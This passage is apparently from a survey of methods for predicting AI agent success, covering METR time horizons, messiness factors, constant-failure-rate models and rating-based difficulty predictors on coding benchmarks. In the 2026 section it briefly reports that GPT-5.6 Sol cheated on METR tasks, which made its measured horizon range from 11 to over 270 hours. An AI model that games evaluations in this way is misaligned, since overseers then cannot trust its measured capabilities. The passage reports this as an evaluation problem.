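Later work on language models hints that load does interact with the task. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, kept each problem the same and changed only its presentation, which is a cleaner test of extraneous load than comparing different tasks. One of their changes was to shuffle together the statements of several problems. The results are averages for five open models:

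| Type of problem | In order | Shuffled | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of facts | 97.9% | 83.7% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 89.5% | 55.1% | 38% |
| Analogies | 49.7% | 18.5% | 63% |

The models lost a larger share of their accuracy on problems that were harder to begin with. We would expect this if the two kinds of load made each other worse, but the three types differ in other ways, and shuffling may just do more damage to an analogy. Gupta and colleagues mostly varied one factor at a time, and they note that several factors together might reinforce or offset one another.

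They also found large effects with stronger models. Surrounding a question about a contract with irrelevant text from other contracts lowered scores by an average of 26.9 points out of 100 across four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these tests involved agents, whose context fills up with the results of their own tool calls.

In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) varied both kinds of load together, using logic puzzles where a series of statements changes facts about several people. They controlled the number of statements, the number of people and attributes, and the share of statements relevant to the question. Across 22 models, the number of statements mattered most. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100% with 20 statements to 76% with 250.

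Distraction had a less obvious effect. Most models did worst when between a quarter and half of the statements were relevant, and better at either extreme. In ToolLoad-Bench's formula, more distraction can only lower predicted performance. But these puzzles had a fixed length, so a puzzle with more irrelevant statements also had fewer changes to track, and the two effects may have opposed each other. Kaiser and colleagues' regression has a separate term for each factor but none for interactions between them, which they leave to future work.

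Testing for an interaction is easy once each task has both scores. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks when both kinds of load are low, and 60% when only one is high. If the loads add up, it should solve 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 45% when both are high, and a much lower rate would mean each load worsens the effect of the other. Wang and colleagues already have both scores for all 500 tasks, so they could run this comparison without testing any more agents.

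## METR's human completion times and messiness ratings

The evaluation group METR tracks AI progress using human completion time, which is how long a task takes a skilled person. This measure is much simpler than any score built from acts, cues or dependencies. On METR's tasks, it predicts agents' results well enough that a taxonomy would be worth using only if it added information beyond completion time.

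### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from four file names, take people a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

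METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. On all but the shortest tasks, the professionals worked in the same environment as the agents. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the length is 40 minutes. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours, and still had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

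Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time))

This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty. The horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. These two figures give a β of about 0.7, so each doubling of human time halves the odds of success, from even at one hour to about 1 to 2 at two hours (a 33% chance) and about 1 to 4 at four hours (19%).

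According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for an hour.

METR's definition of a task also includes some of Wood's coordinative complexity. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. By this rule, thirteen independent lookups would be only as long as one, but if each lookup depended on the one before, their lengths would be added together.

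### How much time explains

The logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variance in success rates, averaged across models. Most of the human measures that Kordi and colleagues tried on exam questions explained far less. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and almost any sensible measure would separate a multiple-choice question from a day's work. Evaluators usually need to rank tasks that are much closer in length.

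Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on a later set of 228 tasks. They used the data to estimate the shape of the curve that converts human completion time into difficulty. Difficulty rose with time overall but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

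Part of the reason may be how people spend their time on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent between 25% and 75% of a 5- to 15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This adds to the completion time without making the work harder.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve also made better predictions than METR's straight line on held-out task families. This test compares two ways of using completion time, but it doesn't compare time with difficulty labels or complexity scores.

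Human completion time only partly explains which tasks models fail. Models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.7. After Kwa and colleagues controlled for task length, the correlation was still 0.38, so some tasks are harder for many models than their length suggests.

### Whose time?

Hackman's objection applies to completion times, since they depend on the worker as well as the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories to deal with the same four issues. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. The three models tested failed at it in every run, which would be surprising for a five-minute task. Across the issues, the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

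However, errors in the times matter for predicting failure only when they differ between tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between workers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But if every task's time is 2.3 times too long, the fitted horizon is too, so the predicted success rates stay the same. An error that differs between tasks could arise if, for example, METR gave its harder tasks to stronger workers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

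Difficulty for AI follows human time quite closely, which is the best reply to Hackman's objection. Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory (IRT) to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time predicted this difficulty well overall, though their method pulls each estimate towards the value expected from the task's human time, which makes the match look slightly better than it is. In BRIDGE, a 2026 framework, IRT difficulty also tracked the logarithm of human time.

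This result supports using human completion time as a predictor, provided that similar workers do every task. It doesn't answer Hackman's point about explanation, because knowing how long a task takes people doesn't explain why agents fail at it.

The link between human completion time and difficulty may also be specific to this kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

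### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls in the way a radioactive substance decays:

P(success) = 0.5^(human time / half-life)

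The half-life is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. We would expect this if a task were a series of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that is 19 minutes, not far from METR's figure of 15 minutes. Its 90% horizon should be about 9 minutes and its 99% horizon about 51 seconds.

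With the same 50% horizon, Ord's curve and METR's give similar predictions for short tasks but very different ones for long tasks:

| Human time | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 66% | 70% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 24% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

Ord judged that the two curves fit METR's data about equally well. Ord's curve has one adjustable parameter instead of two, which is a reason to prefer it, but Ord did not formally compare the fits and called the results suggestive.

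A constant failure rate fits the longest tasks poorly. METR's suite includes seven machine learning research tasks with a nominal length of eight hours. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so at a constant failure rate it would succeed on these tasks about 5% of the time, but it succeeded 40% of the time. The sample is very small, and eight hours was the time limit for people, not the time they needed to reach the passing score. But people also did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the slower decline may come from combining the results of strong and weak workers.

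Later models also depart from the predicted ratio between horizons. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about 1 hour for 80%. The ratio is 0.07, whereas Ord's model predicts 0.32. METR corrected a fitting mistake soon afterwards, but only a very large correction would have closed that gap.

Repeated attempts at the same task are the clearest evidence against a constant rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so Ord's model gives it a 40% to 63% chance of success on each attempt at a task that takes 90 minutes to 3 hours. With METR's usual six attempts, all six should have the same result on only about 3% to 7% of these tasks. But METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of sets of repeated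 attempts, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

So a 50% success rate at two hours mostly means that the agent can do some two-hour tasks and can't do others. Something other than length separates the two groups, and a complexity taxonomy might help identify it. Ord's model could give each task its own failure rate, but an evaluator would then need a way to predict those rates.

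The timing of mistakes also fits a constant failure rate poorly, though this evidence is weaker. If an agent has a 50% chance of success and fails at a constant rate, half of its failed runs should go wrong in the first 42% of the task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to their first serious error, and half of these errors came in the first 18% of the run. But they measured position by counting the agents' own steps, and an agent that struggles on after a mistake adds steps, which makes the mistake look earlier than it was.

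### Sixteen messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents did worse in "messier" environments, such as those without clear feedback. To measure messiness, they gave each task one point for each of sixteen factors that applied. The factors came from METR's view of how real work is harder than its own tasks, so they match the human taxonomies only loosely.

| Factor | A task gets the point if… | Closest match |
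|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | it comes from or represents real work, without simplification | none |
| Limited resource | success depends on using something scarce well, such as a fixed number of guesses | none |
| Hard to reset | the agent can't easily return to the starting state | none |
| Irreversible mistakes | a fairly weak worker might well do permanent damage in the first half | none |
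| Dynamic environment | the situation changes even if the agent does nothing | Wood's dynamic complexity |
| Unclear causes | the agent can't easily tell its own effects from other causes | Campbell's uncertain links |
| Human scoring | software alone can't score the result | none |
| Implicit requirements | a result can meet the stated conditions and still be useless | Liu and Li's ambiguity |
| Unstated scoring | the agent must choose a course without knowing exactly what counts | Campbell's conflict, Liu and Li's ambiguity |
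| Exploited weaknesses | an opponent takes advantage of poor play | none |
| No answer checker | checking the answer takes real work | Wood's component complexity |
| Real-time coordination | the agent must manage several processes or work with others as events unfold | Wood's coordinative complexity |
| Self-modification | the agent must change its own code or build itself a tool | none |
| Self-improvement | the agent must make itself better at a wide range of tasks | none |
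| Information seeking | the agent must find out things it couldn't have known in advance | Wood's component complexity |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty | Liu and Li's novelty |

The Madrid flight task would score about 4 for messiness because it represents real work, the agent has to look up flights, the fare can change, and a non-refundable ticket makes the task hard to reset. It probably wouldn't get the point for irreversible mistakes, since booking comes in the second half of the task.

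Half of the messiness factors have no clear match in the human taxonomies. Two of these, whether the task is hard to reset and whether mistakes are irreversible, concern what happens after an error. Wood's score for the flight task is 28 whether or not the ticket is refundable, because the correct sequence of acts is the same. But an agent that books the wrong flight can recover only if the ticket is refundable. This seems a serious omission from Wood's model for predicting failure.

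On the messiness list, a task gets the point for novelty only if its unusual feature is a significant source of difficulty, so the rater has to judge difficulty to score messiness. This brings back some of the circularity Hackman warned about.

### What messiness adds to time

Kwa and colleagues first predicted each task's success rate from its length, then compared the difference between actual and predicted success with its messiness score. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If length alone predicts 60% for two tasks of average messiness, and one of them then gains three points, the expected rate for that task falls to about 36%. (In one place the paper instead defines the difference as a fraction of the predicted rate. On that definition, three points would reduce 60% to about 45%.)

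Messiness explained about a quarter of the variance in these differences (R² = 0.251), which are the part of performance that task length leaves unexplained. If length explained 83% of the total variance on the same tasks, adding messiness would raise the explained share to about 87%. Messiness could contribute more than this, because messier tasks also tend to be longer and this method attributes any shared effect to length.

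The effect of messiness could also be smaller on new models. Kwa and colleagues chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, and they warn that the adjustment may work less well for models released much earlier or later. They also fitted the slope and measured its R² on the same tasks. Adding up the points assumes that a changing environment is as harmful as a missing answer checker, which nobody has shown.

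Agents improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both groups. Messiness therefore looks more like a fixed addition to a task's difficulty than something that stops newer models from improving.

This conclusion applies only to fairly clean tasks. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The linear trend between messiness and success can't be extended that far, since nine extra points would lower the predicted success rate by 73 percentage points. Complexity measures seem to add information beyond completion time, but METR's tasks include very little of the work where they might add the most.

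One small experiment suggests that changes that make a task harder for people can make it easier for agents. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a set of research files, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the report's name from the instructions. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. Anyone predicting from human time or an intuitive view of messiness would have expected it to fall. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", while the file used the name "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

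### Longer and more open-ended tasks in 2026

By 2026, the best models were close to the limit of METR's suite. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR now marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

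Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon even less certain. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. In a research note, METR (2026) calls it the most important source of uncertainty because tasks of the same length vary in topic and messiness. With so few tasks, the mix at each length is partly due to chance. If the longest tasks are unusually clean, the estimated horizon will be too high for typical work of that length.

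*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new tasks METR added in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some are much longer than the old ones and have estimated human times, while others are more open-ended. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of seven months.

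Models did much worse on the new tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks would probably get messiness points for human scoring and implicit requirements, so the results fit the earlier finding about messiness. They also show that a time horizon of a week is a poor guide to how well a model will do this kind of work, even when the work takes a person much less than a week.

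Tests on organizations' own work gave similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Messiness could account for much of this gap, but so could errors in the extrapolation or differences in how each company timed its tasks. Scoring the companies' tasks on METR's sixteen messiness factors would help to separate these explanations.

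## Predicting results on tasks that no agent has tried

Kwa and colleagues checked the effect of messiness on the same tasks they had used to estimate it. Three groups have instead used ratings or other features of each task to predict results on held-out tasks. None of the three counted acts, cues and dependencies as Wood did, though some of their ratings measure something similar.

### Fifteen ratings of a coding task

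Ge and colleagues predicted agents' results on SWE-bench Verified and three other coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks from a wider range of codebases, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests command-line work. In GSO, the agent has to make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's improved version without breaking it.

Claude Opus 4.6 read each task's description, tests and reference solution and rated twelve features. GPT-5.4 rated the last three features in the table after exploring the codebase as an agent, with instructions not to solve the task.

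| Feature | Scale | What a high rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Solution hint | 0–3 | the description gives away the solution |
| Domain knowledge | 1–5 | the fix needs obscure or highly specialised knowledge |
| Logical reasoning | 1–5 | the fix needs deep reasoning about edge cases or system behaviour |
| Atypicality | 1–5 | the task is of a rare or new kind |
| Verification difficulty | 1–5 | it's hard to check that a solution is correct |
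| Error specificity | 1–5 | the report gives an exact error message or failure |
| Debugging complexity | 1–5 | finding the cause needs a deep investigation |
| Codebase scope | 1–5 | the problem affects the whole system |
| Similar issue likelihood | 0 or 1 | the bug is a common type with known solutions |
| Side effect risk | 1–5 | the fix could easily change other behaviour |
| Test coverage of edge cases | 1–5 | the tests check many unusual inputs |
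| Solution complexity | 1–5 | the reference solution makes large or subtle changes |
| Codebase scale | 1–5 | the codebase has more than 10,000 files |
| Fix localization | 1–5 | the whole fix fits in one function |
| Language complexity | 1–5 | the solution needs several languages or unusual tools |

The kernS task, for instance, would probably get a high rating for error specificity, because the report includes the input that causes the crash.

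The prediction method has two stages. The first fits an IRT model to the results on the known tasks. The second keeps the fitted difficulties fixed and looks for weights that turn the ratings into a difficulty:

predicted difficulty = b + w₁ × rating₁ + w₂ × rating₂ + … + w₁₅ × rating₁₅

Ge and colleagues choose the weights by ridge regression, which keeps the squared errors small but penalises large weights, so that the formula is less likely to fit quirks of the known tasks. For a hidden task, they calculate the difficulty from its ratings and put it into the IRT formula with the agent's ability. Suppose the weight for debugging complexity is 0.4, and two tasks have the same ratings except that one gets 2 for debugging and the other gets 4. The second task is 0.8 points more difficult, so an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at the first would have a 31% chance of succeeding at the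 second.

This method uses the same weights for every agent, so it can't represent a feature that causes much more trouble for one model than for another. For example, long tasks may be especially hard for a model with memory problems.

### Results on hidden tasks

The main alternative to the ratings was a text embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces from a text. Similar texts tend to have similar embeddings. Ge and colleagues made one from each task's description and reference solution. The table shows the AUC for each method, including the baseline (each agent's average success rate) and the oracle, which serves as an upper bound (an IRT model fitted with the hidden results included).

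| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Text embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Fifteen ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Embedding and ratings | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Oracle | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The ratings closed about half of the gap between the baseline and the oracle on SWE-bench Verified, and about a third on the other benchmarks, so they clearly contain information about which tasks agents fail. Their advantage over the embedding is much smaller, and on SWE-bench Pro the embedding did slightly better. The best argument for the ratings may be that a benchmark designer can read them to see why a task should be hard, which isn't possible with an embedding.

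Much of the useful information came from the reference solution and the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the description alone reached 0.786, compared with 0.845 when the raters had all the information. (This comparison used the fifteen most useful ratings each time, so the figure differs slightly from the one in the table.) On GSO, ratings of the description alone reached 0.710, no better than the baseline, while ratings based on all the information reached 0.774. A request to make a function faster gives little indication of how hard that will be. This method therefore works best for tasks that no agent has tried but that somebody has already solved.

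The choice of rater also mattered on GSO. When Ge and colleagues combined the ratings with the embedding, the AUC was 0.804 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main rater, 0.746 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.701 with GPT-5.4. On the two SWE-bench benchmarks, the results were almost the same with all three raters.

### The comparison with difficulty labels

Ge and colleagues don't test the benchmarks' own difficulty labels as a rival predictor. The comparison would have been easy on SWE-bench Verified, which has developers' time estimates for all 500 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the rater's prompt included the benchmark's label of easy, medium or hard. The researchers reasoned that a benchmark designer would have a rough idea of difficulty anyway. That is reasonable for making predictions, but the Terminal-Bench ratings may partly repeat the label.

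The prompt also told the rater that the purpose was to predict difficulty, and several features come close to being direct ratings of difficulty. For example, a rater who gives a task 5 for debugging complexity has more or less said that it will be hard. The results may therefore show mainly that Claude Opus 4.6 is a good judge of how hard coding tasks are, and not that these fifteen features are the right way to describe them. Asking the same model for a single rating of how hard each task is would help to separate the two explanations. If that rating predicted results as well as all fifteen features, rating the features separately would not improve the predictions.

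The way the researchers chose the features also introduced a small data leak. They extracted 28 features and picked 15 by hand for being useful across all four benchmarks. They made this choice on a different random split, which reduces the problem, but the split was drawn from the same tasks.

### Hiding a whole benchmark

Predicting results on a new benchmark is harder, because the known results come from other benchmarks and few agents have been tested on several of them. Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the model and one for the scaffold, because models and scaffolds appear on several leaderboards much more often than any particular combination does. They trained the predictor on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth.

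| Predictor | SWE-bench Pro hidden | GSO hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Text embedding | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Fifteen ratings | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Embedding and ratings | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Oracle | 0.913 | 0.912 |

The ratings predicted results better than the embedding on both benchmarks, and adding the embedding to the ratings made the predictions worse. This is some evidence that named features transfer better to new benchmarks than a general description of the text does.

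The gains over the baseline, 0.125 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.106 on GSO, are harder to interpret because the baseline is weak. It uses each model's average success rate on the other benchmarks, which depends on which of them the model was tested on. A good model tested only on a hard benchmark will look worse than a mediocre one tested only on an easy benchmark. The IRT model corrects for this, so part of the gain probably comes from better estimates of the models' abilities. In the earlier test, where the baseline could use results from the same benchmark, it reached 0.656 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.718 on GSO. If good estimates of ability are enough to reach those figures, the task ratings add only about 0.04 and 0.025.

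### Why one constant difficulty earns an AUC of 0.715

Krsteski and Meyer measured how much of the AUC can come from the agents alone. They collected results for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, which cover coding, web navigation, office work, mathematics and cybersecurity. Their data include 497 agents, built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds.

If every task has the same predicted difficulty, an IRT model ranks attempts only by the agents' ability. The AUC is then the probability that a randomly chosen success came from a stronger agent than a randomly chosen failure did.

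Suppose a strong agent solves eight of ten tasks and a weak agent solves two. A predictor scores each attempt only by which agent made it, giving the strong agent the higher score. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures makes 100 pairs. In 64 of them, the success belongs to the strong agent and the failure to the weak one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In another 32, both attempts belong to the same agent, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, though the predictor uses no information about the tasks.

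Krsteski and Meyer tried several deliberately poor predictors on their real data:

| Predicted difficulty | AUC | Task pairs within a benchmark in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty fitted to the results themselves | 0.937 | 100% |
| The average of the task's benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same constant for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
| The fitted difficulties, shuffled among tasks | 0.610 | 50% |

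The two zeros occur because tied predictions don't count as correctly ordered. Even the benchmark average, which can't rank the tasks within a benchmark, reaches 0.806. Shuffled difficulties do worse than a constant because they hide some of the real differences between agents.

The baseline for an AUC should therefore be the AUC for the same agents when every task is assigned the same difficulty, not 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, that baseline is roughly 0.72. The ratings reach 0.840, so they improve on it by about 0.12, much less than the 0.34 implied by a baseline of 0.5.

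### Ranking tasks within a benchmark

Krsteski and Meyer remove this inflation by predicting each task's difficulty relative to the rest of its benchmark and reporting rank correlations. Information about which agents are strong or which benchmarks are hard then doesn't improve a predictor's score.

Their best single type of feature is entropy, the quantity that TACOM calculates from graphs of a procedure. Here it measures a language model's uncertainty about what comes next in a text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes its reasoning about the task without attempting it. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, then reads that reasoning and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). The idea is that harder tasks lead to less predictable reasoning.

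The full set of features adds entropy from four more models, the differences between the models, an embedding, information about the benchmark, and some structural properties of the text.

| Features | Rank correlation, familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Text embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
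| Full set | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The full set of features predicts clearly better than text length, so the features capture more than how long the description is. But a correlation of 0.399 accounts for only about 16% of the variance in the ranks, and 0.225 accounts for about 5%. In a second comparison with slightly different settings, the same method ordered 68% of task pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

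The correlations also varied widely between the unseen benchmarks. In that second comparison, the mean was 0.277 and the standard deviation was 0.259, so the predictions for some benchmarks were probably no better than chance. A random forest, which is a more flexible method, did better on familiar benchmarks (0.475) but much worse on unseen ones (0.130). It seems to have learned patterns specific to the benchmarks it was trained on.

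Human completion time may predict difficulty better than any of these features. Krsteski and Meyer had completion times for 1,676 of the tasks. When they left out one benchmark at a time, the average rank correlation between time and fitted difficulty was 0.464, about twice what the full set of features achieved on unseen benchmarks. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different. Completion times also require somebody to do the task or estimate how long it would take. Still, a complexity score that predicts no better than completion time would mainly be useful where no times are available.

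Krsteski and Meyer also suggest using prediction errors to find faulty tasks. If agents fail a task much more often than predicted, the task may be broken, and if they succeed much more often, the agents may have seen it in training. They illustrate this with two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had already audited. Agents solved the first in 9% of attempts, and OpenAI had found that its description left out necessary information. Agents solved the second in 72% of attempts, and OpenAI had found signs that models had seen it before. The errors are in the expected directions, but both tasks had the same predicted difficulty, 0.05 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. The errors therefore differ only because the agents' success rates differ, and those rates alone would have identified the same tasks.

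Nobody tested Wood's taxonomy here, so these weak correlations aren't evidence against it. The features came from descriptions of the task, its environment and the available actions, without a reference solution. A description of the Madrid flight task doesn't include the fact that booking depends on searching. An analyst has to work out such dependencies from a solution. The ratings of GSO tasks also got most of their value from solutions.

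### Eighteen scales for questions

The most developed set of ratings covers questions rather than agent tasks. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates each question on 18 scales, most of which describe an ability or kind of knowledge the question demands.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
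| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other demands (2) | atypicality; volume |

Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, and every level has a written description and three examples. For example, a question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away may get level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

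Volume is the closest to Wood's component complexity. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if all ten are right. The additions require the same quantitative reasoning as a single one, but there are ten chances to make a mistake. A 2025 preprint of the same paper defines volume as proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need, so the scale estimates the quantity that METR measures by timing people.

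Hackman would probably have objected to these scales, since most of them describe tasks by the abilities they require. The levels also define difficulty by how people perform, even though the rater works from written descriptions and doesn't look at anyone's results. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would almost always include someone who could answer it, and at level 4 if it would take a group of 10,000.

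GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people per question. They discussed large disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using only the 19 numbers for each question. They compared these predictors with two black-box predictors that work directly from the text, one that uses word embeddings and one that is a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

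- On new questions from familiar tasks, the scales had an average AUC of 0.84, about the same as the fine-tuned model.
- On tasks left out of training, they reached 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the fine-tuned model and 0.74 for the embeddings.
- On benchmarks left out of training, they reached 0.75, and the other two predictors fell much further.

The predicted probabilities were also accurate. On familiar tasks, they differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 3 for the embeddings and 4 for the fine-tuned model.

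Each AUC covers a single language model, so differences in ability between models can't inflate it, and a predictor that gave every question the same difficulty would score exactly 0.5. This makes an AUC of 0.75 on unseen benchmarks a stronger result than it would be in a test that pools many agents. But differences between benchmarks can still inflate it. GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions correctly on a benchmark of date arithmetic and 27% on one about chemistry. A predictor that can tell these two kinds of question apart will get a good AUC even if it can't rank the chemistry questions by difficulty. The within-benchmark rank correlations that Krsteski and Meyer use would show how much predictive ability remains without the differences between benchmarks.

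Zhou and colleagues also compared their scales with taxonomies that sort questions by subject or by level of learning, and found that their scales predicted success better. Agent evaluation lacks this kind of comparison between taxonomies.

No published experiment found for this comparison has extended the scales to agents, and their designers describe doing so as future work. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, evaluations with the first version use only text, with no external tools and no scale for agentic work. The models in the original study are also old; the strongest was OpenAI's o1. The ADeLe Team, which develops the scales, acknowledges in a 2026 note, *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, that much more capable models and agents have appeared since. It asks other researchers to help write new versions. The team also argues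 that many dimensions together predict more than a single one such as completion time. Its evidence comes from questions, so the claim would need testing on tasks where an agent acts and sees the results.

### When the same agent passes and fails the same task

Any score assigned to a task gives the same prediction for every attempt by the same agent. If an agent books the right flight to Madrid in seven out of ten attempts, a perfect complexity measure could predict the 70% success rate, but not which three attempts would fail.

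*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can have a high AUC despite this limit. In its example, an agent attempts two tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each, and solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns each attempt its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts, but 0.5 within each task.

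The same thing happens in a larger set of 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models. A predictor that used only the failure rate of each combination of model and task had an overall AUC of 0.945, but within those combinations its AUC was 0.5, which is chance. The overall AUC is hardly affected by this because more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs it compares come from different tasks or different models.

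The proportion of tasks with mixed results gives a better idea of how much a task-level score cannot predict. In one dataset, two models attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times each. One model both succeeded and failed on 41% of the tasks, and the other on 35%. A perfect task-level score could predict every attempt on the remaining tasks, where all ten attempts had the same result, but it could give only the odds of success on the mixed tasks.

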